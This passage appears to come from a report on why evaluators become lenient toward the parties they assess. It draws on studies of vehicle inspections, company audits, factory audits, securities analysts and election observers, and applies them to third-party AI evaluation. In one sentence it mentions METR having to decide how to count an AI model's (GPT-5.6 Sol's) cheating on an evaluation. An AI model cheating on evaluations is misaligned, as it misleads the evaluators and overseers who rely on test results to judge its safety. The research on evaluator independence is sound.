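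*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 private stations in New York State between 2007 and 2010. The state fixed the price at about $27 in and around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so stations could not attract drivers by charging less. Failing a car made its owner 11% less likely to come back the following year. Most stations also did repairs, so losing a customer cost them more in repair income than in test fees. Servicing and repairing a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee, for example, cost an estimated $2,200 a year, and typically about half of a station's income from such work is gross profit.

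The researchers compared pass rates at stations with different numbers of competitors within 0.2 miles (about two city blocks), controlling for each car's make, model, age and mileage, as well as the neighbourhood and year. About 93% of cars passed overall. Each additional competitor raised the chance of passing by just under 0.1 percentage points on average, so roughly one in every hundred cars that would otherwise have failed passed instead. The first competitor had about three times this average effect.

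Such a small difference could easily come from something other than leniency, and the researchers did not retest the cars. Instead they looked at where the effect appeared and where it did not:

- **Stations that could not lose customers.** Some stations tested only the vehicles of their own organisation, such as a city government or a utility. Having other stations nearby did not raise their pass rates.
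- **Cars that were harder to pass falsely.** A mechanic can hide a fault by erasing the codes stored in a car's computer, but this also resets the computer's self-checks. The rules allowed two unfinished self-checks on cars from 1996 to 2000 and only one on newer cars. Competition raised pass rates for the older cars and had almost no effect on the newer ones.
- **Owners who were less likely to switch.** Competition raised pass rates for ordinary cars but not for luxury cars, whose owners were less inclined to look for another station.

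Better service, or mechanics learning from their neighbours, would not easily explain all of these patterns together. New stations also responded to competition at least three times as strongly as established ones. They had few regular customers and could not cut prices to attract more. New York's penalties were evidently not enough to stop the cheating, although the state revoked 66 stations' licences and suspended 109 after nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits in 2010.

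The small effect in New York may reflect local conditions more than the effect of competition in general. In *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026) studied Chile, where the government decides how many firms may inspect vehicles in each area and about half the areas have only one. The government added firms in 13 areas, mostly because the number of vehicles had grown. The researchers used more than 15 million inspections of vehicles at least ten years old to compare results for the same vehicle and the same firm before and after a competitor arrived.

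When a competitor entered, the chance of passing the whole inspection, which covers emissions and safety, rose by nearly 10 percentage points at the existing firm. The pass rate for emissions alone rose by about 5 points from 90%, roughly halving the share of cars that failed. The rise was greatest where the existing firm had faced no competition, and further competitors had little additional effect. This would explain why one more competitor had so little effect on New York's stations, most of which already had competitors. Barahona and colleagues also found almost no effect when they applied the New York method to Santiago, where several firms compete.

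Pass rates began to rise at least two quarters before the new firm opened. Existing firms knew about a year ahead that a competitor was coming, and the researchers think these firms were building a reputation for easy passes. Concern for reputation encouraged leniency because drivers were the only people the firms had to impress.

Two firms serving the same area would both be better off if both stayed strict. They share a fixed pool of drivers, since every car has to go to one of them, and false passes put their permission to operate at risk. But each can win drivers from the other by being lenient, and loses drivers if it alone is strict. Barahona and colleagues therefore recommend that firms compete for the right to be the only firm serving an area, as already happens in Ireland, Portugal and Spain. Where a single firm is impractical, they suggest assigning each driver to a station and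 charging those who want to switch.

They also report that air pollution rose by about 20% where a competitor had entered. That is surprisingly large, given that cars are only one source of the fine particles they measured. They acknowledge that a study in California found no measurable effect of smog-check repairs on air quality. The evidence on pass rates is much firmer, because it comes from tracking individual vehicles through a sudden change in the number of firms.

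### Company audits and consulting fees

Companies choose and pay the auditors who check their accounts, and many buy tax advice or consulting from the same firm. Critics worry that an auditor will not risk a large consulting contract by insisting on an unwelcome finding. Auditors reply that they learn about the client's business through consulting, which improves the audit. Accenture's joint business group with Anthropic raises the critics' concern about AI evaluation.

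Much of the research looks at going-concern opinions, in which an auditor warns that a company may not survive, usually over the coming year. The warning can frighten lenders and customers, so managers have reason to resist it. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non–Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, tested whether auditors gave fewer warnings to companies that paid them more for other services. They found no significant association between the warnings and fees for other services, audit fees or total fees. The result held in several alternative analyses.

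In Australia, by contrast, Geiger, Basioudis and DeLange found that auditors were less likely to issue a going-concern warning to a distressed company the more it paid them for non-audit work. Callaghan, Parkash and Singhal (2009) suggest that differences between the two countries may explain why earlier research found no effect among distressed American companies but fewer warnings for bankrupt Australian companies that paid higher non-audit fees. *A meta‐analysis of the determinants of modified audit opinion decisions*, which pooled many studies, also found that auditors with higher non-audit fees gave fewer warnings and other qualified opinions, but the effect was significant only outside the United States.

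The type of company does not seem to account for the split. *Auditor Fees and Going-Concern Reporting Decisions on Bankrupt Companies* examined 203 companies that went bankrupt between 2002 and 2013 and found no significant relationship between auditor fees and going-concern reporting. Bankruptcies are useful here because all of these companies failed, so a missing warning was at least a missed chance to alert investors. Among companies that are merely in trouble, fewer warnings could mean that auditors were lenient or that they knew their clients well enough to tell which would survive.

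Going-concern opinions may be the wrong place to look for the effect of consulting fees. A company close to collapse has little future business to offer, so its auditor gains little by pleasing it. Staying silent is also risky for the auditor, since the company may fail within months and its investors will ask why nobody warned them. If auditors do give in to clients who buy consulting, they are more likely to do so for a large, healthy company that wants to report slightly higher profits.

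Researchers try to detect that sort of leniency with discretionary accruals, the part of reported profit that depends on managers' judgement, such as their estimate of how many customers will never pay. An unusually large amount may mean that the auditor let managers make the accounts look better than they should, or that the business had an unusual year. *Non-Audit Service Fees and Audit Quality* notes that both accruals and going-concern opinions may be too weak as measures to detect a real effect. A finding of no link is therefore limited evidence that ties do no harm, particularly if auditors respond to a tie by checking less carefully.

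Other studies measure how investors react, for example how much a share price moves when a company announces its profits. A smaller movement may mean that investors trust the audited figures less. These studies show what investors believe about the auditor. Investors can see the consulting fee but not the audit work, so they may distrust an honest auditor because the arrangement looks bad.

*The impact of auditor-provided non-audit services on audit quality* (Quick, Sánchez Toledano and Sánchez Toledano, 2023) reviews this research and concludes that earlier studies do not clearly prove that other services harm the actual quality of audits, but that higher non-audit fees do go with lower perceived quality. Fees for tax advice appear to be less of a problem. Companies choose how much consulting to buy, so those that buy a lot may differ from the rest in ways that affect both their finances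 and their audits. None of these studies had random assignment or back-checks like those in Gujarat.

### Which force has the firmest support

The best-supported finding is that evaluators become more lenient when clients can leave, and the strongest evidence for it comes from vehicle inspections. In Chile, the clearest case, the same firms passed the same cars more often once drivers could go elsewhere. In New York, stations without customers to lose did not respond to competition. In both places, drivers wanted only a pass and nobody else scrutinised the certificate. The evidence from corporate bond ratings is weaker, since American studies disagree about the effect of competition, and the rise in ratings after issuers began to pay may partly reflect better information.

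The case against evaluators selling other services is less settled. Company auditors who sell other services to their clients tend to issue fewer warnings, but this link appears mainly outside the United States. There is better evidence that selling these services damages investors' confidence. Repair work probably made New York inspection stations more eager to keep their customers, but the study did not separate its effect from that of the inspection business itself.

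Reputation is the hardest of the three forces to test, because if it worked, researchers would find no bias. The lack of a link between fees and going-concern warnings in the United States is consistent with the reputation argument, but the test may have been too weak to detect leniency. The argument is most plausible for short-term share recommendations, where readers lose money on bad advice and find out quickly, and least plausible for vehicle inspections, where a reputation for leniency brought in customers.

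## Relational pressure without a fee

Fees, competition from rivals and consulting contracts can give evaluators financial reasons to be lenient. But an evaluator that gets no money from the assessed party may still go easy on it, because its staff want to keep a good working relationship with the people whose work they judge. Under this relational pressure, evaluators may read unclear evidence in the assessed party's favour, feel that they owe it something after a favour, overlook or excuse problems at a place they know well, or worry that it will stop cooperating. Even METR, which accepts no funding from AI developers, could be exposed to this pressure in all four ways.

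### Judging unclear evidence

Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, tried to explain why American auditors had approved misleading accounts at companies such as Enron, an energy company that went bankrupt in 2001. They argue that most auditors never knowingly choose between doing a thorough audit and colluding with the client's managers, although economists had mostly assumed that they do. In the process they call moral seduction, small pressures to favour the client build up over time while the auditors go on believing that they are objective.

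People with a stake in the answer pay more attention to evidence that supports the conclusion they want, and they examine conflicting evidence more critically. Accounting rules leave a lot to judgement, so an auditor can often arrive at the client's preferred figure by steps that each seem defensible. Auditors also usually review figures that the client has already prepared, and Moore and colleagues cite research suggesting that people are more willing to approve someone else's biased proposal than to make one themselves.

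Small concessions can then lead to larger ones. Moore and colleagues imagine an auditor who, in the first year, lets the client use an accounting practice at the limit of what the rules allow. In the second year the client goes slightly past that limit, and the auditor accepts this because objecting would call the earlier decision into question. In the third year the auditor approves accounts that clearly break the rules, hoping that the client will fix the problem before the next audit. By the fourth year the auditor and the client are both hiding what they have done.

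The threat of punishment may do little to stop this. An auditor who objects will certainly disappoint people he works with every day and may lose income immediately, while staying quiet carries only some chance of disgrace at an unknown date. People often risk a large loss to avoid a smaller certain one, so the auditor may stay quiet even when objecting would be the better choice on average.

In 2000 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) held hearings on whether consulting work had made auditors less independent. According to Moore and colleagues, the commissioners looked for an email or memo that would prove deliberate bias, and the industry's lobbyists replied that nobody had shown a single audit to be tainted. If the bias is unconscious, no such memo will exist. The theory of unconscious bias is therefore hard to test with real audits, because a biased auditor and an unbiased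 one leave the same records. In a published dispute over the theory, Nelson argued for trusting the profession and collecting more data before reforming it. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues (2006) replied in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated* that doing nothing was the greater risk.

Experiments can avoid this difficulty by giving people different roles and asking them to judge the same evidence. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports three such experiments. In the first, 139 auditors at one of the four largest accounting firms read five invented cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Nine later withdrew their answers. Half the auditors were told that the company in the case had hired them as its auditor, and the other half that they were working for a potential outside investor.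 Those working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor.

The cases had no correct answers, so the experiment can't show whether the company's auditors were too lenient or the investor's too strict. It also involved no real client and no money. On the other hand, the auditors had reason to be alert to bias. They had recently moved from Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, after a court convicted that firm of obstructing justice, and the consent form they signed had "Auditor independence and bias" in its title. The researchers also varied whether participants worked out their own figure before or after judging the company's, and found no detectable difference. This is some evidence against the idea that the bias comes from reviewing another person's figures.

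The second experiment put 112 members of the public into groups of four. Each group had a buyer and a seller of a fictional company, and an agent advising each of them. All four read the same information. Each agent saw their client's public estimate of the company's value and either endorsed it or suggested changes. The agents then gave the researchers a private valuation that their clients would never see. The researchers asked them to make it as impartial as they could, and paid them an extra $3 if it came within $3 million of the $14 million value set by a panel of professors.

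The sellers' agents privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. This difference cost them money, so they were probably giving their sincere opinions. The difference remained when the researchers accounted for the clients' estimates, which the agents had seen first and which may have influenced them.

The agents knew that their roles had influenced them but greatly underestimated how much. The sellers' agents thought their role had raised their valuations by about $0.9 million, and the buyers' agents thought their role had lowered theirs by about $0.1 million. Correcting for these estimates would have closed only about an eighth of the gap. The agents could also bet on their own accuracy, and those closer to the experts' figure were no more likely to do so.

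The researchers paid some agents a flat $9, paid others according to how well their client did in the sale, and let the remaining clients reward their agents afterwards. The form of payment had no detectable effect on the agents' private valuations, but it did affect their advice. Agents who hoped for a reward endorsed their client's estimate unchanged only 17% of the time, compared with about half in the other two groups, and most of the changes they suggested moved the estimate further in the client's favour. The form of payment therefore seems to have influenced what agents told their clients more than what they believed. But there were only 56 agents, divided among six combinations of role and payment, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect on belief.

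These agents had a partisan job before they were asked to be impartial, and evaluators normally have no such job. The effect was much smaller among the professional auditors, whose job was only to judge the accounts. Together the experiments make it plausible that working for one side changes how people honestly read the evidence, but they give little idea of how large the effect is in a real evaluation. It should be greatest where the evidence allows very different readings, as it did when METR had to decide how to count GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating.

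### Returning a favour

An evaluator may also feel obliged to repay a gift or favour, even if nobody has asked for anything in return. In *You Owe Me*, Malmendier and Schmidt (2017) studied this with students in Munich. One student, the chooser, picked one of two products for another, the client, who received whatever that product paid. Each product was a gamble with two equally likely payoffs. In each round, the seller of one product got an extra token, which he could keep or give to the chooser, who would then receive two tokens. The chooser also received a wage of 20 tokens a round to act in the client's interest, whichever product she picked.

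Malmendier and Schmidt designed the game to remove the ordinary reasons for rewarding a gift. Sellers decided whether to give one before they knew how good their product was, so choosers could not infer quality from a gift. Everyone was anonymous and changed partners each round, and sellers never learned which product the chooser had picked. A chooser therefore could not earn more gifts by favouring the seller who had given her one.

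In a 2012 working paper, Malmendier and Schmidt describe experiments with 356 students. They report how often choosers picked the product of the seller who could give a gift, and compare this with how often they picked it in a version of the game where gifts were impossible.

| Seller's product, compared with its rival | Gifts impossible | Gift given | Gift withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| All rounds | 34% | 68% | 21% |
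| Better by 2 points on average | 92% | 93% | 56% |
| Equal on average | 42% | 85% | 26% |
| Worse by 2 points on average | Almost never | 47% | Almost never |
| Worse by 6 points on average | Almost never | 49% | Almost never |

A gift worth a tenth of the chooser's wage doubled the seller's chance of being picked. The bottom row is the most striking because the rival product there was better for any sensible client, whatever the client's risk tolerance. Choosers easily recognized this when gifts were impossible, yet about half picked the worse product after a gift.

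Unlike Moore's agents, the choosers knew roughly how far they had strayed. They estimated that they had picked the client's preferred product 64% of the time, which was almost exactly right. Nearly all of them also believed that sellers gave gifts to influence them, but they thought other choosers had served their clients less well than they had. Malmendier and Schmidt cite a survey in which 39% of trainee doctors thought gifts from drug companies affected their own prescribing, while 84% thought such gifts affected other doctors. Relational pressure can therefore work on people who know about it, and telling evaluators to watch for it may not be enough.

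Choosers were more generous to sellers when someone else bore the cost. In a version of the game without a client, choosers kept the payoff from the product they picked. Gifts still influenced them when the products were of similar value, but fewer than 5% picked a product that was worse by six points, compared with about half of those choosing for a client. Evaluators are in a similar position to the choosers with clients, since the people a lenient report could harm are mostly strangers to them. In *The Challenge of Auditor Independence*, Bazerman made this point to the SEC about auditors, who know the managers of the companies they audit but are unlikely to have ties to the investors and lenders a wrong report would hurt.

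Malmendier and Schmidt also tried some common remedies. Telling clients about the gift and the chooser's decision barely changed what choosers did. Tripling the gift reduced its influence, with choosers picking the giver's product 50% of the time instead of 68%. *You owe me* (Romagnoli, 2017), a summary for the American Economic Association, puts the reduction at 22% in the published study, which had grown to 740 students. Malmendier and Schmidt suggest that people reward a favour for exceeding what they expected, and that choosers had come to expect the larger gift.

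The evidence on gift size is inconsistent, though. In a field experiment, a charity sent out 10,000 letters asking for money. A small gift in the envelope raised the number of donations by 17%, and a large one by 75%. Perhaps recipients expect no gift, so a large one exceeds their expectations by more. The result on disclosure may not carry over to evaluators either. The students were anonymous and changed partners every round, so they had little to lose when a client learned what they had done, while an evaluator named on a public report can lose readers' trust.

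Malmendier and Schmidt cite a review of 29 articles which found that doctors who received gifts from drug companies prescribed more of those companies' products. Such gifts often come with information about the product or the prospect of more gifts, so studies of doctors can't show that obligation was the cause. The laboratory game isolates obligation and shows that a favour can influence a decision even when no further reward is expected. But it leaves out professional duty and reputation, and a trained evaluator might resist better than a student did.

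Sellers who could have given the choosers a token but kept it did much worse than sellers who never had one to give, even when their product was the better one. If evaluators react the same way, they may be too harsh on a developer that refuses help they expected, such as free computing. In that case, a milder report on a generous developer than on an unhelpful one would not prove that the evaluator had flattered the generous one.

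### Knowing the people and the place

Many clothing, toy and electronics brands buy from factories they do not own, and hire auditors to check working conditions there. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) studied what affected the number of violations these auditors recorded. One of the world's largest such auditing companies gave them its records of 16,795 audits at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. The researchers counted only violations that auditors treated the same way everywhere, such as child labour, excessive hours, pay below the minimum wage and blocked fire exits. The average audit recorded 6.5 of these violations.

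| Feature of the audit | Difference in recorded violations |
|---|---|
| The team included someone who had audited the factory before | 0.3 fewer (4%) |
| The factory or its agent paid, instead of the brand | 0.6 fewer (8%) |
| The team was all female, instead of all male | 0.35 more |
| The team was mixed, instead of all male | Nearly 0.5 more |
| Each extra training course taken by the best-trained auditor | 0.14 more |

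A returning auditor was associated with about half as large a reduction in recorded violations as a fee paid by the factory's side. By contrast, teams with longer service at the auditing company recorded more violations, although the gain shrank over the years. A graduate degree made no detectable difference.

Factories seem to improve between audits, or at least to get better at passing them. A factory's second audit recorded 0.9 fewer violations than its first, and its fourth recorded 2.8 fewer. Returning auditors might therefore record fewer violations even if familiarity had no effect on them. Short and colleagues accounted for this by comparing each factory with itself over time and allowing for whether an audit was its second, third or later. They could then test whether, for example, a factory's third audit recorded fewer violations with a familiar auditor than expected for a third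 audit.

The pattern seems unlikely to have arisen because better factories obtained familiar auditors more often. Managers at the auditing company told the researchers that they assigned staff according to language, availability and the need for a qualified leader on each team. Brands nearly always decided which factories to audit and who paid. The results were similar when the researchers left out each factory's first audit, or the 751 audits that followed outside certification schemes, where the factories might have chosen the auditor.

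Nobody repeated the audits independently, as the engineers did in Gujarat, so the true number of violations is unknown. The researchers also cannot tell why returning auditors recorded fewer violations. Friendship with managers might have made auditors reluctant to write down what they saw, which would lower the disclosure rate in the reporting identity. Auditors might instead have gone back to the problems they had found last time and missed new ones, which would lower the detection rate. Or managers might have learned what a particular auditor looked for and fixed only those things.

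In their third experiment, Moore and colleagues tested whether personal acquaintance alone had an effect. Another 112 people played the game of buyers, sellers and agents, with every agent on a fixed fee. Some agents never met their client, some sat beside the client but exchanged only paperwork, and some first chatted with the client for a few minutes about their home towns and hobbies. The sellers' agents again gave higher private valuations than the buyers' agents ($16.5 million and $11.3 million), but the closeness of the relationship made no significant difference. Agents who never met their client leaned towards the client's side by $1.4 million, compared with $3.5 million for the others, but a difference of this size could be chance in so small a group. This result does little to contradict the one from the factories, because a few minutes of conversation creates a much weaker relationship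 than years of site visits.

Familiarity can also help an evaluator find problems. Several managers of auditing firms told Short and colleagues that auditors who knew a factory and its staff could work faster. Trust also makes people more willing to talk, which may be one reason why audit teams with women recorded more violations. Most of the workers in these factories were women and most of the managers were men, and auditors said in interviews that female workers spoke more openly to female auditors. The researchers also considered other explanations, such as women applying rules more strictly.

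If openness is the explanation, it matters who trusts the auditors. Workers who trust an auditor may reveal problems that managers would prefer to hide, but an auditor who is close to the managers may give them the benefit of the doubt. The same applies to evaluators embedded at an AI developer, who may get to know the executives who negotiated the visit better than they know the engineers.

### Keeping access

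Securities analysts, who forecast companies' profits and advise investors which shares to buy, are the closest comparison to AI evaluators in their need for access. Most work for brokers and are not paid by the companies they write about. But they can make better forecasts if those companies' managers answer their questions, and managers can choose which analysts to answer.

Brokerage analysts seldom gave bad news before American regulators intervened. In 2000, when share prices fell broadly, 99% of their recommendations were still "strong buy", "buy" or "hold", according to SEC commissioner Laura Unger, cited by Moore and colleagues. This figure alone is weak evidence about the effect of access, because many analysts worked for banks that wanted other business from the same companies.

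Terence Lim's *Rationality and Analysts' Forecast Bias*, published in 2001, explains why even an analyst who cares only about accuracy might flatter managers. Lim measured inaccuracy by the average squared error of a forecast, which has two parts:

**average squared error = bias² + variance**

Bias is how far forecasts are too high or too low on average, and variance measures how widely they scatter around that average. An analyst without access to managers might make honest forecasts of profit per share that are right on average but typically miss by 10 cents, for an average squared error of 100. If she flatters managers by raising every forecast by 3 cents, they start to talk to her, and what she learns reduces the scatter to 8 cents. Her average squared error is now 73, the sum of the squared bias (9) and the variance (64), so her forecasts are more accurate than before she inflated them.

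This makes the argument for friendly evaluators more precise, but the calculation treats errors in both directions as equally harmful. A regulator deciding whether a product is safe enough to sell may care much more about errors that make it look safer than it is. Also, investors soon see the actual profits and can correct for an analyst's optimism, while readers of a safety report may never learn what it left out.

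Lim found that individual analysts' forecasts fitted this model. They were more optimistic when analysts needed managers' help more, for example when a company's profits were hard to predict from public information. However, such profits also leave more room for honest wishful thinking, so the pattern does not prove that analysts were trying to please anyone.

In *The Effect of Issuing Biased Earnings Forecasts on Analysts' Access to Management and Survival* (2006), Bin Ke and Yong Yu tested whether analysts benefited from issuing forecasts that managers like. Managers tend to prefer forecasts that are high early in the year, which supports the share price, and slightly too low just before the results, which lets the company beat expectations. Analysts who followed this pattern made more accurate forecasts than others and were less likely to lose their jobs, whether or not their employer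 had an investment banking business. This makes it harder to attribute the pattern to banking fees.

Regulation Fair Disclosure (Reg FD), an SEC rule that took effect in October 2000, bars companies from giving important unpublished information to selected analysts or investors without also making it public. In *Favorable versus Unfavorable Recommendations*, also published in 2006, Shuping Chen and Dawn Matsumoto compared the periods before and after the rule. They could not observe private conversations, so they looked at whether an analyst's forecasts became more accurate relative to other analysts' after the analyst issued a recommendation. Before the rule, analysts who issued favourable recommendations improved more than those who issued unfavourable ones. They found no such difference after the rule.

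The most natural explanation is that managers had been rewarding favourable analysts with information and that the rule largely stopped them. This is uncertain because the rule applied to all listed American companies at once, which left no similar group for comparison. It also took effect as the boom in technology shares was ending, which changed both companies' prospects and analysts' advice. The result concerns what managers gave to analysts, and does not show that analysts became more candid once favourable coverage no longer brought them information.

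Managers could still favour friendly analysts in public. William Mayew's *Evidence of Management Discrimination Among Analysts during Earnings Conference Calls* (2008) found that analysts with more favourable recommendations were more likely to get to ask a question on the calls where managers discuss company results. Analysts who downgraded a company became less likely to get a question, but the drop was smaller for prestigious analysts. A well-known evaluator may likewise be less likely than a newcomer to lose access after criticising a developer, because outsiders would notice if the developer stopped working with it.

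## Progress bias and political relationships in election observation

Governments do not normally pay the international observers who judge their elections. But observers can come only if the government invites them, so they depend on its cooperation, much as analysts need managers to talk to them. Observers also answer to sponsors, often other governments, which may want to stay on good terms with the host. Most hope the host country will become more democratic, so they may approve a bad election because the one before it was worse.

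### Who observes elections, and who pays

Observers assess an election against the country's laws and international standards. A small team usually arrives early to study the campaign and the political background, and a larger one comes to watch the voting and the count. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, the political scientist Judith Kelley (2012) reports that the average mission had 80 observers on election day, spent 24 days in the country and produced a 39-page final report.

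Many election observation missions come from intergovernmental organisations such as the European Union, the African Union and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). Others come from nonprofits such as the Carter Center, which rely on donors, including governments. The host country seldom pays for the mission, but it may belong to the organisation that judges its election. The OSCE's members, for example, include Russia, the United States and the countries of Central Asia.

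Governments want observers' approval because it helps them be accepted as legitimate at home and abroad. Opposition parties hope that observers will hold the ruling party to account, according to ACE Project, an online reference work on elections. A bad verdict can be dangerous for a government. In the 2000s, protesters brought down several governments in former Soviet states after disputed elections. Mochtak, Drnovsky and Lesschaeve (2021), in *Bias in the Eye of Beholder?*, write that the OSCE helped mobilise the public by exposing fraud. Approval can discourage challenges to a result. The losing candidate in Ukraine's 2010 presidential election dropped her challenge partly because observers had endorsed the vote.

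In *The Pseudo-Democrat's Dilemma*, Hyde asks why leaders who plan to cheat invite observers who may catch them. Part of the answer is that observation has become normal. By 2012 observers attended 80 to 85% of elections in countries that were not established democracies, so a government that refused them would seem to have something to hide. A government that lets them in can still hope for a mild verdict.

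### Judging an election by the one before it

Progress bias means judging the assessed party by how much it has improved when the stated standard is absolute. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an election needs 60 points out of 100 to count as acceptable. Two countries hold elections with the same amount of ballot stuffing and the same press restrictions, and both score 50. Country A's previous election scored 30 and country B's scored 70. An unbiased observer would report that both of the new elections fail the standard.

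A biased observer in effect adds something for improvement and takes something away for decline:

**judged quality = actual quality + b × change since the last election**

An unbiased observer has a *b* of zero. If *b* is one half, the results are:

| | Last election | This election | Judged quality | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 30 | 50 | 60 | Acceptable |
| Country B | 70 | 50 | 40 | Unacceptable |

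Observers can say that an election was better than the last one without showing progress bias, provided that the improvement does not alter their verdict. They can also use a country's history as evidence without bias when they see only part of what happened. But country A has the worse record, so using its history would normally make observers more suspicious of it, whereas progress bias makes them more lenient.

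Observers have reasons to give credit for progress. Officials who have taken political risks to make an election cleaner may lose influence if foreign observers condemn it anyway. A harsh verdict can also set off riots, or lead the government to ignore observers' advice and stop inviting them. Kelley found that observation does the most good where a country is already moving towards democracy and people at home are pressing for change, so shutting observers out does the most harm in those countries.

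The case against crediting progress is that a voter who reads that an election was acceptable cannot know whether it met the standard or was merely less bad than expected. Endorsement can also help a leader who did not win stay in power. It weakens the incentive to hold honest elections, since politicians have little to fear from observers who will not criticise them. Under the formula above, a government whose elections alternate between 30 and 50 points wins approval every second time without ever meeting the standard, while one that stays at 55 never wins approval.

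Kenya's election of December 1992 shows how observers can mix the two standards. It was the country's first multiparty election in 26 years, held a year after President Daniel arap Moi gave up one-party rule under pressure from foreign donors. The campaign was violent and tilted in Moi's favour, and he won with little more than a third of the vote against a divided opposition. The Commonwealth's observers would not call the process wholly free and fair, but praised it as a giant step towards multiparty democracy. It was one compared with one-party rule, but Kenyans could not learn from that comparison whether Moi would have won a fair contest.

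It was unclear what to compare Cambodia's 1998 election with. A vote in which Hun Sen's opponents could stand was an improvement on the previous year, when he had ousted his co-prime minister by force, but it looked more like a decline from the UN-organised election of 1993. The joint group that coordinated many of the foreign observers endorsed the vote, while some other observers were much more critical. Kelley notes that the widely differing assessments gave politicians plenty to exploit. Fear of renewed fighting may have encouraged the mild verdicts as much as any wish to reward progress, and a single case is not enough to separate the two motives.

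### Comparing verdicts with the evidence behind them

For years, critics of observers relied on cases like these. Kelley built two datasets to find out whether the leniency was systematic, and *Election quality and international observation 1975-2004* (Kelley and Kolev, 2010) describes them. One records what observers wrote. The other uses the US State Department's annual human rights reports as a second source on how each election went, including elections nobody observed.

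According to the codebook for the observers' reports, Kelley's *Dataset on International Election Monitoring (DIEM)* (2010), two trained students coded every document separately and then settled their differences under supervision. They first read only a report's introduction, summary and conclusion, along with any press statements, and recorded whether the organisation judged the election acceptable, ambiguous or unacceptable. They then used the whole report to rate specific problems from none to major. These included flaws in the law, as well as cheating, administrative failures and violence, both before the vote and on election day.

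Coding the verdict separately lets researchers compare an organisation's headline with its own evidence. A statement that an election reflected the will of the people but was marred by serious irregularities counted as acceptable. Observers who issue such a statement have found the problems and published them, so their detection and disclosure rates may both be high. They are lenient in judging how serious the problems were, and readers who see only the headline will miss this.

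A weakness of this method is that if observers also leave problems out of the body of the report, the evidence will seem to justify the mild verdict. The State Department's reports are a partial check on such omissions, but the department has its own diplomatic interests and may rely on the same observers.

In *D-Minus Elections*, Kelley (2009) used data on 591 missions to test whether favourable verdicts were associated with anything besides the quality of the election. In effect, she compared each verdict with those observers gave to other elections with similar kinds and levels of irregularities. After allowing for these irregularities, she still found that endorsements were associated with observers' hopes for democracy, their fears of violence, and the interests of their member states or donors.

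She later grouped these influences into five biases, which ACE Project summarises from her book on the subject.

| Source of bias | How it affects verdicts |
|---|---|
| Undemocratic members | Intergovernmental organisations with less democratic members criticise undemocratic governments less |
| Subtlety | Open fraud around election day leads to a bad verdict more often than administrative or earlier problems do |
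| Special relationships | Observers go easier on countries that matter to their donors or member states, for example as recipients of aid |
| Progress | Observers praise partial improvement, hoping to encourage more of it |
| Stability | Observers soften a verdict that might lead to violence |

Subtlety bias is not necessarily selective reporting, because an organisation may give little weight to early or technical problems in every country. ACE Project points out that the organisation may have chosen this weighting deliberately. The effect is still unfair, because it favours governments that cheat early and quietly, for instance by keeping opponents off the ballot.

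The question of stability is harder, because a truthful report could get people killed. ACE Project says an organisation may delay its statement until tensions ease. A delay doesn't change the verdict, but the winner may take office before anyone hears the criticism.

In special relationships, unlike the ties described so far, the pressure comes from the evaluator's own sponsors. Kelley found that small nonprofits criticised elections more freely than large regional organisations. But the large organisations often had better equipment, higher-level contacts and more power to make governments listen. A government institute that tests AI models would be in a similar position if its government were courting the developer.

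Observers can also gain a stake in an election by helping to run it. Kelley cites the 1996 election in Bosnia and Herzegovina, which the OSCE supervised, as an example of a conflict of interest that produced bias. The OSCE could not have called the election a failure without admitting that its own work had failed. An AI evaluator that helped to design a developer's safeguards would face the same difficulty if it later assessed them.

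Kelley found that more than half of observed elections had at least a moderate level of problems, going by the strictest assessment where several organisations were present. Even the moderate level included serious irregularities, yet observers called just over a fifth of elections unacceptable. Bias does not explain the whole difference, because some verdicts were ambiguous and serious problems do not always change who wins.

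She also rated the organisations, counting one as high quality if it criticised highly problematic elections at least half the time. She identified those elections from the State Department's reports or from what other observers had said. Eight organisations met this undemanding standard, including the Carter Center, the OSCE and the European Commission.

Kelley found many organisations that were too lenient, but no evidence of any that had invented allegations of fraud. She concluded that when observers disagree, the most critical assessment is usually the most credible.

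### How much credit for progress?

In *Double standards*, Dodsworth (2018) estimates more directly how much progress affects a verdict. She examined whether Western observers accepted worse elections in sub-Saharan Africa than elsewhere. In an earlier calculation, observers alleged fraud 4% less often there, but that calculation did not control for the quality of the elections.

Dodsworth studied 633 national elections that Western observers attended between 1991 and 2012. The observers alleged significant fraud in 22% of them. She measured the quality of each election with a 0-to-1 index from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project that asks experts on each country to rate matters such as vote buying, intimidation and the independence of the electoral authorities. She then estimated how likely observers were to allege fraud in elections of the same quality in different places,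 controlling for each country's wealth, foreign aid, natural resources and recent history.

For an election with a quality of 0.3, the estimated chance of a fraud allegation was about 21% in sub-Saharan Africa and 47% elsewhere. Observers were also roughly half as likely to allege fraud if the quality of a country's elections had just risen by 0.1 as if it had just fallen by 0.1. This is close to the comparison between countries A and B, because the estimate holds the quality of the present election constant, so improvement means that the previous election was worse.

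Observers might also be harsher after a decline because the fraud is easier to find. A government that has only recently begun to cheat may do it clumsily, or in ways that stand out against the country's earlier elections. If the experts' ratings don't account for this, part of the effect would come from a higher detection rate rather than from any wish to reward improvement.

Progress explained part of the African gap between 1991 and 2001 but not between 2002 and 2012. Observers still appeared to give credit for progress in the later period, as the estimated effect of better elections was about as large, although it was statistically weaker when Dodsworth used a narrower measure of natural resources. But Africa's share of the credit changed. Many African countries were moving towards democracy in the 1990s, so progress accounted for some of the leniency they received. The worldwide movement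 towards democracy later stalled, yet the gap between Africa and other regions grew.

Even for the earlier period, the evidence that progress explains the gap depends on how progress is measured. Adding the change in election quality to the analysis reduced the gap only slightly. When Dodsworth measured progress with two other well-known ratings of democracy, the gap shrank below conventional statistical significance.

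Her other results fit some of Kelley's biases better than others:

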